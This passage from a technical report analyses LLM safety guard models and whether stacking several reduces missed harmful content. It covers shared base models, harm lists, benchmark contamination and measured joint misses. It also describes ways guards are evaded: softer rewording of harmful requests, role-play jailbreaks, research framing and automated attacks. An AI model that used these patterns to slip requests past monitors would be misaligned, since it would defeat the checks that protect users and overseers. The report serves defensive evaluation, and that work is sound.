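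More generally, if the filter is right about a type of text with probability *a*, and its errors are independent of the annotators' errors, then

(right labels ÷ wrong labels) after filtering = (right labels ÷ wrong labels) before filtering × *a* / (1 − *a*)

In the example, the ratio falls from 4 to about 2.7. Filtering improves the labels where the model is right more than half the time and makes them worse elsewhere. Even where filtering helps, a model that is right about 80% of hard texts still discards a fifth of the correct labels on them. If two makers clean different datasets with the same model, both datasets will lose the same kinds of example, even if they share no texts.

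Mistral AI's synthetic data may offset some of this. A language model rewrote safe texts into harmful ones, each meant to fit one category but not a similar one. In a test on written policies, adding this data to the public data raised recall from 46% to 95%. The synthetic data could fill gaps in the public data, but only with kinds of harm that the rewriting model can produce.

### Product names and owners

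A stack can contain more product names than makers. Alibaba developed three of the guards in Wu and colleagues' list, Octopus, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, and all three start from Qwen models. A single vendor's catalogue can also include related models under different names. NVIDIA's offers Meta's Llama Guard 4 alongside NVIDIA's own NemoGuard, which carries the notice "Built with Llama".

In these cases the documentation shows the connection, but a hosted service's documentation may not. A provider could run an open guard behind its own interface and sell it under its own name, and a customer who saw only the scores would have trouble telling. A deployer that added the open version of that guard to its stack would then be running the same model twice.

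If one firm buys another's guard business, a deployer using both firms' guards has one supplier instead of two. That supplier immediately controls pricing, updates and retirement for both guards, but the overlap in the inputs they miss changes only if the new owner starts training them on the same data or replaces one with the other.

### Counting the ancestors of a three-vendor stack

Suppose a company with customers in many countries wants three guards from three makers to check its chatbot's responses. It picks Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard-Qwen and HaloGuard 2.0-Poly, all of which handle at least 17 languages.

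| | Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard-Qwen | HaloGuard 2.0-Poly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Alibaba | Carnegie Mellon and Allen Institute for AI | Astroware AI |
| Base model | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
| Main training data | Alibaba's own collection | PolyGuardMix | PolyGuardMix |
| Known teacher | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | GPT-4, through WildGuardMix | GPT-4, through WildGuardMix |

The three guards in the stack come from different makers, but all are built on Qwen models, each from a different generation. All three could therefore inherit any weakness in a particular language that persists across Qwen generations. PolyGuard-Qwen and HaloGuard 2.0-Poly also share their main training data and their known family of teachers, so the stack has only two main bodies of training data and two known families of teachers. If GPT-4 misjudged some kind of response in WildGuardMix, both of these guards could inherit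 the error.

The company could replace HaloGuard 2.0-Poly with gpt-oss-safeguard, which would add a second family of base models. The loss of accuracy looks small. Lenin and colleagues list an F1 of 83% for HaloGuard 2.0-Poly on PolyGuard's multilingual responses and 80% for gpt-oss-safeguard, though the second figure comes from a slightly different version of the test. It is impossible to say whether the swap would also add a separate teacher, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it labelled the guard's training data, and it also made GPT-4, the teacher for much of PolyGuard's data.

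ShieldGemma shares the least with the other candidates. It has a different base model, its training text comes mostly from Gemini, and people labelled that text. Its only known link to the other guards is Anthropic's data. But Google generated the synthetic training text in English only, and the largest ShieldGemma has an F1 of just 50% on the multilingual responses, which makes it the weakest candidate for this company's purpose.

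Deployers can't choose between guards just by counting the sources they share, because a common base model, teacher or dataset only explains how two guards could fail together. Later training may have removed the weakness, or taught one guard to recognise what the other misses. Guards with no known common source can also share a weakness. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) links a weakness in WildGuard to its training data, but also finds it in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which have no documented connection to that dataset. A deployer can use lineage to decide which pairs of guards to test first, but not as a substitute for testing.

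## Shared definitions of harm

Guards that share no base model, dataset or teacher can still miss the same inputs if their makers define harm the same way. Most makers write or borrow a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories with definitions, and use it to label their training data. They label a text that fits no category "safe", so the guard learns to pass similar texts. *SingGuard* (2026), the technical report on a guard from the Chinese company Ant Group, acknowledges that a risk outside the rules in force may be classified as safe.

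When a guard model passes text that its maker's list of harms doesn't cover, it is working as the maker intended. A deployer who considers the text harmful would still count this as a miss, and a second guard whose list has the same gap will probably miss the text too, even if it is built on a very different model.

### What the lists cover

The table compares four lists, taken from Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), Microsoft's description of the harm categories in Azure's filters, and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the report on one of Alibaba's guards. "Partly" means the definitions include only some forms of the harm.

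| Harm | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI | Azure | YuFeng-XGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse of children | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hate against groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insults and bullying | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Graphic descriptions of violence | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Help with fraud or hacking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exposure of private data | Yes | No | No | Yes |
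| Defamation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Financial, medical or legal advice | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| False information about voting | Yes | No | No | No |
| Academic cheating | No | No | No | Yes |
| Code with accidental security holes | No | No | No | No |

The number of categories is a poor guide to coverage. OpenAI has 13 and Meta has 14, but OpenAI's cover only six broad subjects because it splits each subject into two or three categories. Self-harm, for example, has three: content that promotes it, statements of intent, and instructions. Azure has four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grades the content in each by severity.

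Other lists add subjects that these four leave out or include in another category. SingGuard has separate headings for politically sensitive content, animal abuse and the safety of AI agents. Meta puts cruelty to animals under violent crimes.

### How lists spread

Since version 2, Meta has based Llama Guard's harm categories on a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. *Llama-Guard-3-1B* uses the consortium's 13 hazards. Llama Guard 4 adds a fourteenth category for attempts to abuse the tools a chatbot uses to run code.

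Another widely used list of risks began as part of *S-Eval* (2024), a test for language models. It sorts risks into eight broad dimensions, which it divides further over four levels. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) counts 102 risks at the finest level. The YuFeng-XGuard team adopted this taxonomy because creating a new one could have introduced new biases and inconsistencies. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used it for a guard that writes out its reasoning before it decides.

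YuFeng-XGuard's 28 harm categories include all 25 of ConsisGuard's, under the same names. The other three cover leading minors into harmful behaviour, abusing or exploiting them, and involving them in crime. ConsisGuard therefore has no specific category for a text that encourages a 14-year-old to drink. Wang and colleagues don't assume their list is complete.

These examples don't show that the whole industry uses one list. Meta makes every Llama Guard, and Alibaba staff worked on both guards that use S-Eval's taxonomy. A deployer who pairs YuFeng-XGuard with ConsisGuard gets nearly the same list from both, but pairing YuFeng-XGuard with Llama Guard 4 gives two different lists.

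Definitions can also spread through training data. Ant Group took public safety datasets, matched their categories to its own, and had a language model check the result. The examples get new category names, but any gaps in the original datasets remain.

### What a shared gap does to a stack

Suppose 10% of the texts that a deployer considers harmful fall outside every guard's list, and every guard misses all of them. On the other 90%, each guard misses 5%, independently of the others. One guard alone misses 14.5% of harmful texts. Two guards together miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1, or 10.2%, compared with 2.1% if all their misses were independent. A third guard lowers the rate only to 10.01%, and no number of guards can bring it below 10%.

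A guard with a different base model or better training data would help with the 90%, where there is little left to gain. To reduce the other 10%, the deployer needs a guard whose maker defines harm more broadly, or one that lets the deployer set its own rules.

Harms can also fall between categories. Suppose a manager wants to dismiss an employee for reporting a safety violation, and asks a chatbot to write a courteous performance review that justifies the dismissal on other grounds. Many companies' codes of conduct forbid such retaliation, but it doesn't clearly belong to any category in the four lists.

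| List | Nearest category | Why it may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Defamation | Covers only verifiably false statements; the review may select true ones |
| OpenAI | Illicit | Covers advice on how to commit wrongdoing; the review contains none |
| Azure | Hate and fairness, which includes bullying | The language is polite and attacks no group |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Social ethics | May apply, but the examples given are cheating and extreme selfishness |

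Even when a category applies, the guard may lack the facts it needs. Meta warns that judging content about defamation, intellectual property and elections can require up-to-date knowledge, and recommends more complex systems for products where these categories are especially important. A guard that sees only the review can't take the safety report into account, and neither can a second guard that reads the same text.

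### Testing guards against real policies

In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested guards against rules that organisations publish. The benchmark is also called Poly-Guard, but is unrelated to the multilingual guard PolyGuard. The team collected more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including social-media rules, employers' codes of conduct, guidance from bar associations and the EU's AI Act. They used language models to help turn these into more than 1,000 specific rules in over 400 categories.

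For each rule, a language model with weak or no safety training wrote texts that break that rule. A model then changed each text as little as possible to make it harmless, for example by turning a request to commit fraud into one about preventing it. These pairs are hard for a guard that reacts only to alarming words. The full dataset has more than 100,000 items, roughly half of them harmful.

Kang and colleagues ran 19 guards on these texts at their default settings. The table gives the recall of eight of them, in percent. The figures for social media, regulation and human resources (HR) are averages across their subdomains.

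| Guard | Social media | Regulation | HR | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 3B | 84 | 84 | 88 | 86 | 74 | 84 | 55 | 90 |
| WildGuard | 87 | 81 | 70 | 77 | 64 | 65 | 50 | 86 |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 73 | 72 | 71 | 61 | 36 | 55 | 56 | 81 |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 37 | 31 | 41 | 53 | 33 | 44 | 37 | 80 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58 | 4 | 26 | 61 | 66 | 23 | 29 | 76 |
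| ShieldGemma, 9B | 31 | 8 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 23 | 52 |
| OpenAI, newer service | 15 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 12 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Kang and colleagues don't report joint miss rates, but the table sets limits on them, because two guards together can't catch more than the sum of what each catches alone. A deployer who ran both OpenAI's and Microsoft's services would therefore catch at most 9% of the finance violations and 5% of the law violations, even if the two services never flagged the same text.

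A change at OpenAI suggests how much the list of harm categories matters. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced two categories for advice on wrongdoing. In the GuardSet-X test, the older service caught 0.4% of cybersecurity violations and the newer one caught 47%. On messaging platforms, recall rose only from 7% to 15%. OpenAI also replaced the underlying model, which may explain part of the jump, but a generally better model would not obviously improve so much more in one domain than in another.

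Llama Guard shows a similar pattern over several versions. On rules from Instagram, its F1 for misinformation rose from 5% in version 1 to 69% in version 4, while its F1 for hate speech fell from 78% in version 3 to 73% in version 4. Meta changed the base model and the data along with the list, so this comparison can't separate their effects either.

Some guards evidently catch harms that their makers did not name. The code domain consists of insecure programs and programs that treat groups of people unfairly, such as a salary formula that penalises women. None of the four lists compared above has a category for insecure programs. The highest recall in this domain is 56%, which is well below the best score in any other domain but far from zero. Assuming that guards miss every harm not on their lists is therefore a worst case.

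High recall can also be misleading. Llama Guard 4 caught 66% of the law violations, but its F1 of 57% implies a precision of about 50%. Since about half the texts were harmless, it must have flagged harmless texts about as often as harmful ones. This is probably because its specialised advice category covers legal advice whether or not anyone misuses it. Granite Guardian's precision in the same domain works out to about 87%.

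Some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong, because language models wrote the texts and each label is based on whether the model was told to break a rule or comply with it. The benchmark also takes most of its policies from Western institutions and global platforms. Azure's near-zero scores partly reflect its scope, since Microsoft never presented those four categories as a check on insider trading or forged court filings. The scores measure how well the default product suits these policies, which a deployer in finance or law needs to know, but they don't show that Azure is poor at detecting the harms on its own list.

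### Different lists and disagreement

Guards with different lists of harms can catch violations that the other misses. A bank that used Azure's filters and added Granite Guardian would go from catching none of the finance violations in this test to catching 86%. The gain comes from adding a guard that recognises this kind of harm, and it would be just as large if the two guards made identical mistakes on hate speech.

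Different lists also cause guards to disagree over texts that both interpret correctly. Microsoft's example of medium-severity hate is a remark that old people should stay in nursing homes instead of working, but neither Meta's nor OpenAI's definition of hate includes age as a protected characteristic. Microsoft also counts a plain insult to someone's intelligence as low-severity hate, whereas OpenAI classes abuse of people outside protected groups as harassment. Audits of commercial services have found wide disagreement on hate speech, some of which may come from such differences in definition.

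Meta leaves rival guards out of its published test results because their makers trained them on different policies, which rules out a direct comparison. Alibaba ran into the same problem when it combined public datasets to train YuFeng-XGuard. When its models relabelled the texts by a single standard, some labels flipped between safe and unsafe. The team removed some of these texts, about 10% of the data. It attributes the inconsistency to the datasets' different safety standards, though some of the flips were probably labelling errors.

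Such disagreement can make two guards' mistakes look independent when they are not. Suppose a tester counts medical advice, graphic violence and threats as harmful. Guard A's list covers medical advice and threats, and guard B's covers graphic violence and threats.

| Type of text | Number | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Graphic violence | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
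| Threats | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 300 | 120 | 120 | 20 |

Each guard misses 40% of the texts, so independent misses would give a joint miss rate of 16%. The actual rate is 6.7%, and φ is about −0.39, which suggests an unusually good pair. But on threats, the only harm that both lists cover, the guards miss the same 20 texts and φ is 1. A deployer who cares mainly about threats would gain nothing from the second guard. A tester has to calculate φ separately for each type of harm to find this out.

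The deployer must also decide whose definitions to enforce. If the stack blocks whatever any guard flags, it enforces every list, and Llama Guard's rule on specialised advice could block a clinic chatbot's ordinary medical answers. If it blocks only what every guard flags, it enforces only what the lists have in common. Deployers can avoid some of these conflicts by adjusting the lists. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how to rewrite Llama Guard's categories in the prompt, and Microsoft's *Transparency Note* describes custom categories for Azure.

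## Benchmarks that run many guards on the same prompts

A deployer comparing guards will often start with a benchmark, in which researchers run many guards on the same prompts and publish a score for each. These scores help in choosing one guard but are much less useful for choosing a second, because they don't show whether two guards miss the same prompts. The makers may also have trained their guards on the test prompts.

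### The main comparisons

Harsh and colleagues ranked 14 guards by recall in a study presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Qwen3Guard 4B came first with 83.97%, ahead of an NVIDIA guard with 77% and WildGuard with 74%. Some larger models did far worse. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, missed 67% of the harmful prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion, missed 75%. Qwen3Guard would come tenth if its "controversial" label counted as safe. The ranking also depends on the source of the prompts. On 154 prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of requests that a chatbot should refuse, Qwen3Guard missed 45%, while the next four guards missed none.

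The labels are flawed in a way that matters for studying shared misses. About 73% of the harmful prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, which pairs each prompt with a continuation. Harsh and colleagues averaged Perspective API's scores for the prompt and the continuation, and labelled the item harmful if the average exceeded 0.5 for any of seven kinds of toxicity. Yet they tested the guards on prompts only. If that means the guards didn't see the continuations, a harmless prompt can be labelled harmful because of its continuation, and a guard that correctly judges it harmless is marked wrong. Such items lower every guard's score and make the guards' misses look more alike than they are.

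In 2026, Artificial Analysis tested 13 guards and two general OpenAI models instructed to act as guards. It partnered with NVIDIA, which sells guards and made four of the 13, but says it did the analysis independently. It published the instructions it gave each guard. The 7,232 prompts come from three public sets, and the headline score is the average of a guard's F1 on each. XSTest, which checks whether guards overreact to alarming words, has 450 prompts, so each has roughly 11 times the weight of one of the 5,083 in ToxicChat. The third set, WildGuardTest, comes from the same project as WildGuard's training data, which favours WildGuard even if no test prompt leaked into training.

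Guard makers also run their own comparisons. *Exstill* (2026), a technical report on a processor for language models, compares two in-house guards with four public ones on 72,229 items from 21 benchmarks. The larger in-house guard came within one F1 point of Qwen3Guard 4B, the strongest guard in the comparison, on all four overall measures. But two guards with nearly the same F1 can evidently make quite different mistakes, since in one test of false alarms the in-house guard flagged 9.8% of harmless prompts, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate.

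### Public prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards from six makers on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. The 1,300 public prompts were 800 harmful ones, mostly jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), and 500 harmless chat messages. The other 145 were new, and all but ten were meant to be harmful. Many of these new prompts present the request as academic research or a company's security test.

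Qwen3Guard 8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. All nine guards for which Young lists both figures did worse on the new prompts.

Part of each drop comes from the mix of prompts. Harmless messages make up 38% of the public group and 7% of the new one, so a guard that never flagged anything would score about 32 points lower on the new group. Young's other figures make it possible to separate out the harmful prompts. The last column gives ranges because the paper doesn't report how many of the ten new harmless prompts each guard judged correctly.

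| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91% | 34% | 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 87% | 42% | 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 85% | 47% | 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 66% | 28% | 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety, 8B | 65% | 24% | 49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 61% | 51% | 59% | 47–55% |
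| ShieldGemma, 9B | 58% | 30% | 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56% | 50% | 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51% | 25% | 22% | 19–27% |

On harmful prompts alone, the drop no longer affects every guard. Llama Guard 3 8B and Granite Guardian 3.2 hardly change, while the three guards that did best on public prompts drop the most. On the new harmful prompts, those three do no better than the small Llama Guard, and no guard catches much more than half of them.

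Young recommends considering Granite Guardian 3.2 where new attacks are likely, because its accuracy dropped least. It caught 49.9% of all harmful prompts and explicitly labeled 12.5% safe, so it presumably gave no usable verdict on the remaining 38% or so. Young's scoring treats those cases as errors, though a stack set to fail closed would have blocked them. Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's guard sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it. For example, Granite Guardian wrote a sample fake news article when a prompt asked for one. Young suspects that this behavior comes from the chat models underlying these guards. If so, other guards built on similar models might do the same.

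### Harder prompts or familiar tests?

Young's preferred explanation for the large drops is that guards have adapted too closely to public tests, perhaps because their makers trained on the test prompts (known as contamination). Young acknowledges that the experiment can't prove this, and other explanations are plausible.

The new prompts are probably harder. A request for malware is easy to recognise, but a question about a vendor's verification process could come from a thief or an employee. Young wrote the prompts for the study and may have favoured styles that seemed likely to work. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop but large enough to account for some of the differences between guards.

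Some labels are also debatable. One borderline prompt asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and another, filed under social engineering, asks a shop for a late refund after a death in the family. Passing such prompts apparently counts as a miss in the error figures, but few guard makers' lists of harms would cover them. The annotators agreed closely with each other, but guard makers may not share their definition of harm.

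A cleaner experiment would match new prompts to old ones in subject, length and directness, so that familiarity was the main difference left.

Most of the direct evidence that test prompts get into training data comes from guard makers who checked their own. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish guard, reports that the guard's training data contained 899 of the 900 items in a public Polish test and 765 of the 900 in an adversarial version. Someone had loaded the test files as training examples, and nobody noticed until the team checked the data by source. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that 21.3% of the test prompts in NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 overlapped with its guard's training data, compared with 3.2% for ToxicChat. The true overlap may be higher, because the method can't detect prompts that someone translated before adding them to the data.

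Outsiders usually have to infer contamination from suspicious scores. *GuardNet* (2026) cites an external detector's perfect F1 on a test that overlaps with public data as evidence of memorisation. But its own "unseen" test uses 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set that Young says guards may have learned. Unless a guard's maker publishes the training data, outsiders can't tell whether the guard has seen those prompts.

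Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* page describes a register of guard scores, with a warning where the maker is known to have trained on the dataset used for the test. On the *Nemotron Content Safety* page, NVIDIA's guard has an F1 of 85% on Aegis, with the warning, and 89% on WildGuardMix, without it. The warning doesn't show how much the overlap raised a score, and a score without a warning may still be affected by overlap.

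Adding new datasets helps only if testers report the results on them separately. GuardBench, a comparison from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses 40 datasets, five of them completely new, according to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. IBM's best guards averaged 86% across all 40. If a guard scored 40 points lower on the five new datasets than on the rest, its overall average would drop by only five points.

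Contamination distorts the case for adding a second guard more than it distorts the choice of a first. In the earlier worked example, two guards each miss 2% of most harmful inputs and 60% of the same hard tenth. Suppose both makers trained on the test's hard prompts, so their guards now miss only 2% of those too. The test will then measure a miss rate of 2% for each guard and 0.04% for the pair, with no sign of correlation. On new text, each guard will miss 7.8% and the pair 3.6%. The test therefore understates each guard's miss rate by a factor of four, but the pair's by a factor of about 90. It can't reveal the guards' shared blind spot because both makers trained on the prompts that would have exposed it.

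### What two miss rates leave open

Even a perfectly clean test doesn't give the joint miss rate if it reports only one score per guard. The better guard's own miss rate is still the upper limit, and if the two miss rates add up to more than 100%, some of the misses must coincide. For miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, therefore,

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

In the study by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard missed 16% of harmful prompts and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75%. The share that both missed could be anywhere from 0 to 16%, and would be 12% if their misses were independent. At 0%, gpt-oss-safeguard would catch everything that Qwen3Guard misses, while at 16% it would catch none of it. The correlation between their errors (φ) could be anywhere from about −0.76 to 0.25. Qwen3Guard's higher recall therefore doesn't mean that gpt-oss-safeguard is useless as a backup.

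Miss rates by type of harm narrow the range.

| Type of harm | Qwen3Guard misses | gpt-oss-safeguard misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 2% | 64% | 0–2% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 2% | 39% | 0–2% |
| Hate speech | 10% | 66% | 0–10% |
| Sexual content | 11% | 73% | 0–11% |
| Health misinformation | 18% | 78% | 0–18% |
| Harassment | 22% | 77% | 0–22% |
| Profanity | 24% | 91% | 15–24% |
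| Threats | 27% | 89% | 16–27% |

The pair must miss at least 16% of threats and 15% of profanity, so the overall joint miss rate can't be zero. For the other six types, the table is consistent with anything from no overlap to complete overlap between the two guards' misses.

Such figures are occasionally enough to prove that a second guard helps. MD-Judge, a guard built on the InternLM2 model, missed 43% of harassment and 57% of profanity but only 1% of violence. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, missed 11% of harassment, 8% of profanity and 81% of violence. A stack that blocked whatever either guard flagged would miss at most 11% of harassment, 8% of profanity and 1% of violence, however correlated their errors were. It would also block between 36% and 67% of harmless prompts, since the study's precision figures imply that EthicalEye flagged about 36% of them and MD-Judge about 31%.

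The limits can also show that a pair is worse than its public scores suggest. Qwen3Guard missed at most about 10% of the harmful prompts in Young's public set, so it and WildGuard can't both have missed more than that. Of the 135 new harmful prompts, Qwen3Guard missed at least 86 and WildGuard at least 75. That is at least 161 misses on 135 prompts, so at least 26 prompts (19%) must have got past both guards, however different the guards were.

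### Results that would settle the question

Young's paper doesn't report how many harmful prompts both guards in a pair missed. Young must have had nearly this figure, because the paper compares guards using McNemar's test, which counts the prompts that one guard judged correctly and the other did not. Readers could use those counts to work out how many prompts both guards got wrong, but the paper gives only the test's conclusions.

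Young reports that 291 prompts defeated at least seven of the ten guards. If the guards had erred independently, at their separate rates for harmful and harmless prompts, we would expect about 140 such prompts. Many of the 291 are role-play jailbreaks or requests presented as research. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this excess when some inputs are harder than others, but the excess doesn't show which two guards a deployer should combine.

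The most useful thing a benchmark could publish is a file with one row per prompt, giving the prompt's label, source, type of harm, and each guard's score. Scores are better than verdicts because they let a deployer set two guards to the same false-alarm rate before comparing their misses. The file should also record each guard's version and mark any output without a usable verdict. It should include harmless prompts too, because the number of false alarms a second guard adds depends on how much its false alarms overlap with the first guard's.

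Publishing the prompts would let guard makers train on them and give anyone access to working attacks. Researchers could instead publish every guard's score for each new prompt and identify the prompt only by a number. Outsiders could then calculate joint miss rates but not check the labels, so an independent reviewer would need to see at least a sample of the prompts.

The test also has to be large enough to measure rare joint misses. If two guards miss the same 1% of harmful prompts, a set of 135 will contain one or two of those prompts on average, too few to tell a joint miss rate of 1% from one of 3%.

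## Direct measurements of shared errors

Researchers can count joint misses by running several guards on the same labelled requests and recording which requests get past both guards in a pair. Karne (2026) did this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* with guards from four makers: Llama Guard 3 8B, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard 8B and the 120B version of gpt-oss-safeguard. The four guards are built on base models from different families.

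### Four guards on the same requests

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and used a language model to write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each. Two people checked all three versions of 100 requests and found that nearly all kept the same meaning. Karne then sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt versions at least once, and 340 of the indirect ones. The guard models also flagged indirect versions less often. Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones.

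The test of pairs uses the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Gemma's own training doesn't protect the user on these requests, so a guard's miss matters most here. Karne set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot users. The table gives the results for each pair.

| Pair | Better guard alone misses | Pair misses | Expected if misses were independent | Pair's false alarms | Pair misses when held to 1% false alarms |
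|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard + gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 108 | 79 | 1.8% | 163 |
| Qwen3Guard + gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 121 | 109 | 1.8% | 208 |
| Llama Guard 3 + gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 144 | 143 | 1.7% | 216 |
| WildGuard + Qwen3Guard | 177 | 166 | 126 | 1.5% | 203 |
| Llama Guard 3 + WildGuard | 177 | 175 | 165 | 1.8% | 219 |
| Llama Guard 3 + Qwen3Guard | 245 | 240 | 229 | 1.7% | 299 |

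Some of these second guards add very little to WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 catches 23 of the 344 requests, but WildGuard already catches 21 of those. Qwen3Guard catches 99 but adds only 11 to what WildGuard catches, and it would add 51 if the two guards' misses were independent. The correlation (φ) between their misses is about 0.51, and the maximum possible at these miss rates is 0.65.

The best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, cuts misses from 153 to 108 but raises false alarms from 1% to 1.8%. Loosening one guard's threshold gives most of the same benefit. At 1.8% false alarms, gpt-oss-safeguard alone misses 116 requests, so adding WildGuard catches only eight more. Other pairs do worse than a single guard with a looser threshold. For example, 175 requests get past both WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 at 1.8% false alarms, while WildGuard alone misses 133 at 2%.

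In the last column, each pair may flag only 1% of harmless prompts in total, so both guards need stricter thresholds. Every pair then misses more requests than gpt-oss-safeguard does alone. Overlapping misses only partly explain this. If the best pair's misses had been independent at those thresholds, it would still have missed 149 requests, four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging the two guards' scores worked better for this pair and missed 133. Karne also tested three monitors that read Gemma's internal activations, making 21 pairs in all, and this was the only pair for which averaging beat the best single monitor.

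The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are less certain than the others. Its scores are so close to 1 that numerical noise determines some verdicts, and 17% to 25% of verdicts changed from one run to the next. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs, but reports 153 misses in one table and 162 in others. Some of the model's apparent independence from the other guards may be due to noise.

These requests were also chosen to be hard, and all are single messages in English. The guards saw only the prompt, so a guard on the output might have caught some of Gemma's answers. The results therefore show that guards from four makers share a tendency to treat soft wording as a sign of safety, but the results don't give the joint miss rate for ordinary traffic.

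Retraining one guard reduced this weakness far more than adding another. Karne trained Qwen3Guard further on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings. On 88 requests held out of training, the share that got through fell from 78% to 6%, again with the threshold set at 1% false alarms on ordinary prompts. But false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process, rose from 0.4% to 9.4%.

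### Agreement is not the same as shared misses

Counting how often guards agree is easier than establishing which of them is right. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) had Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard judge five models' responses to 346 harmful questions, with and without documents for the models to draw on. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two.

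ShieldGemma disagrees with the other guards partly because it covers a short list of harms. It flagged 0.2% of the responses about fraud, compared with 15% for Llama Guard 3 and 16% for WildGuard, but it flagged 33% of those about chemical weapons, about twice as many as Llama Guard 3. This disagreement suggests that ShieldGemma could be useful alongside the others, but kappa doesn't measure how many harmful responses both guards missed, because it also counts the harmless responses that both pass and the obvious harms that both flag.

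*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) reports a more extreme disagreement. Two general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Claude model, moderated the same 1,664 answers from biology assistants. Gemini allowed 508 answers that Claude refused, redacted or attached a warning to. Claude would be a very good second check if most of those answers were dangerous, but it would mainly add false alarms if most were harmless. Gemini refused only 21 answers and never redacted one or attached a warning, so much of the gap may come from how readily each model intervened.

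### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured shared failures under deliberate attack. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is fairly easy to trick. Only one of the seven was a guard model, so the study compares kinds of safeguard, not vendors. Two were filters that look for unusual text, and two were probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. The other two were a system prompt that encourages refusals and a method that asks the model several times, with random characters changed, and takes a vote.

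The study separates three quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | How Alotaibi and Ahmed measured it |
|---|---|
| The same behaviours are reachable | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which of 100 harmful requests succeed |
| The same inputs get through | Show every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts |
| The assembled stack is beaten | Attack all the safeguards at once |

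An attacker might get bomb-making instructions past two safeguards by using a different prompt for each, where each safeguard would have blocked the prompt that the other missed. Both safeguards then fail on the same behaviour, but a stack of the two would block both prompts. The formula for the joint miss rate therefore needs φ calculated over the same inputs rather than the same behaviours.

For the behaviours, Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated attack that keeps recombining sentences around the harmful request. The attack involves chance, so they first ran it three times on Vicuna with no safeguard. The successes in any two runs had an average correlation (φ) of 0.620, so two safeguards that did nothing would also show a φ of about 0.62.

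None of the 21 pairs clearly exceeded this baseline. Five were above it, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094. Failures were still highly correlated in pairs without the guard model, with φ from 0.49 to 0.65. Much of that correlation arises because some requests succeed against Vicuna more easily than others, the same effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for software. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded with no safeguard reduced the average φ for these pairs from 0.585 to 0.171.

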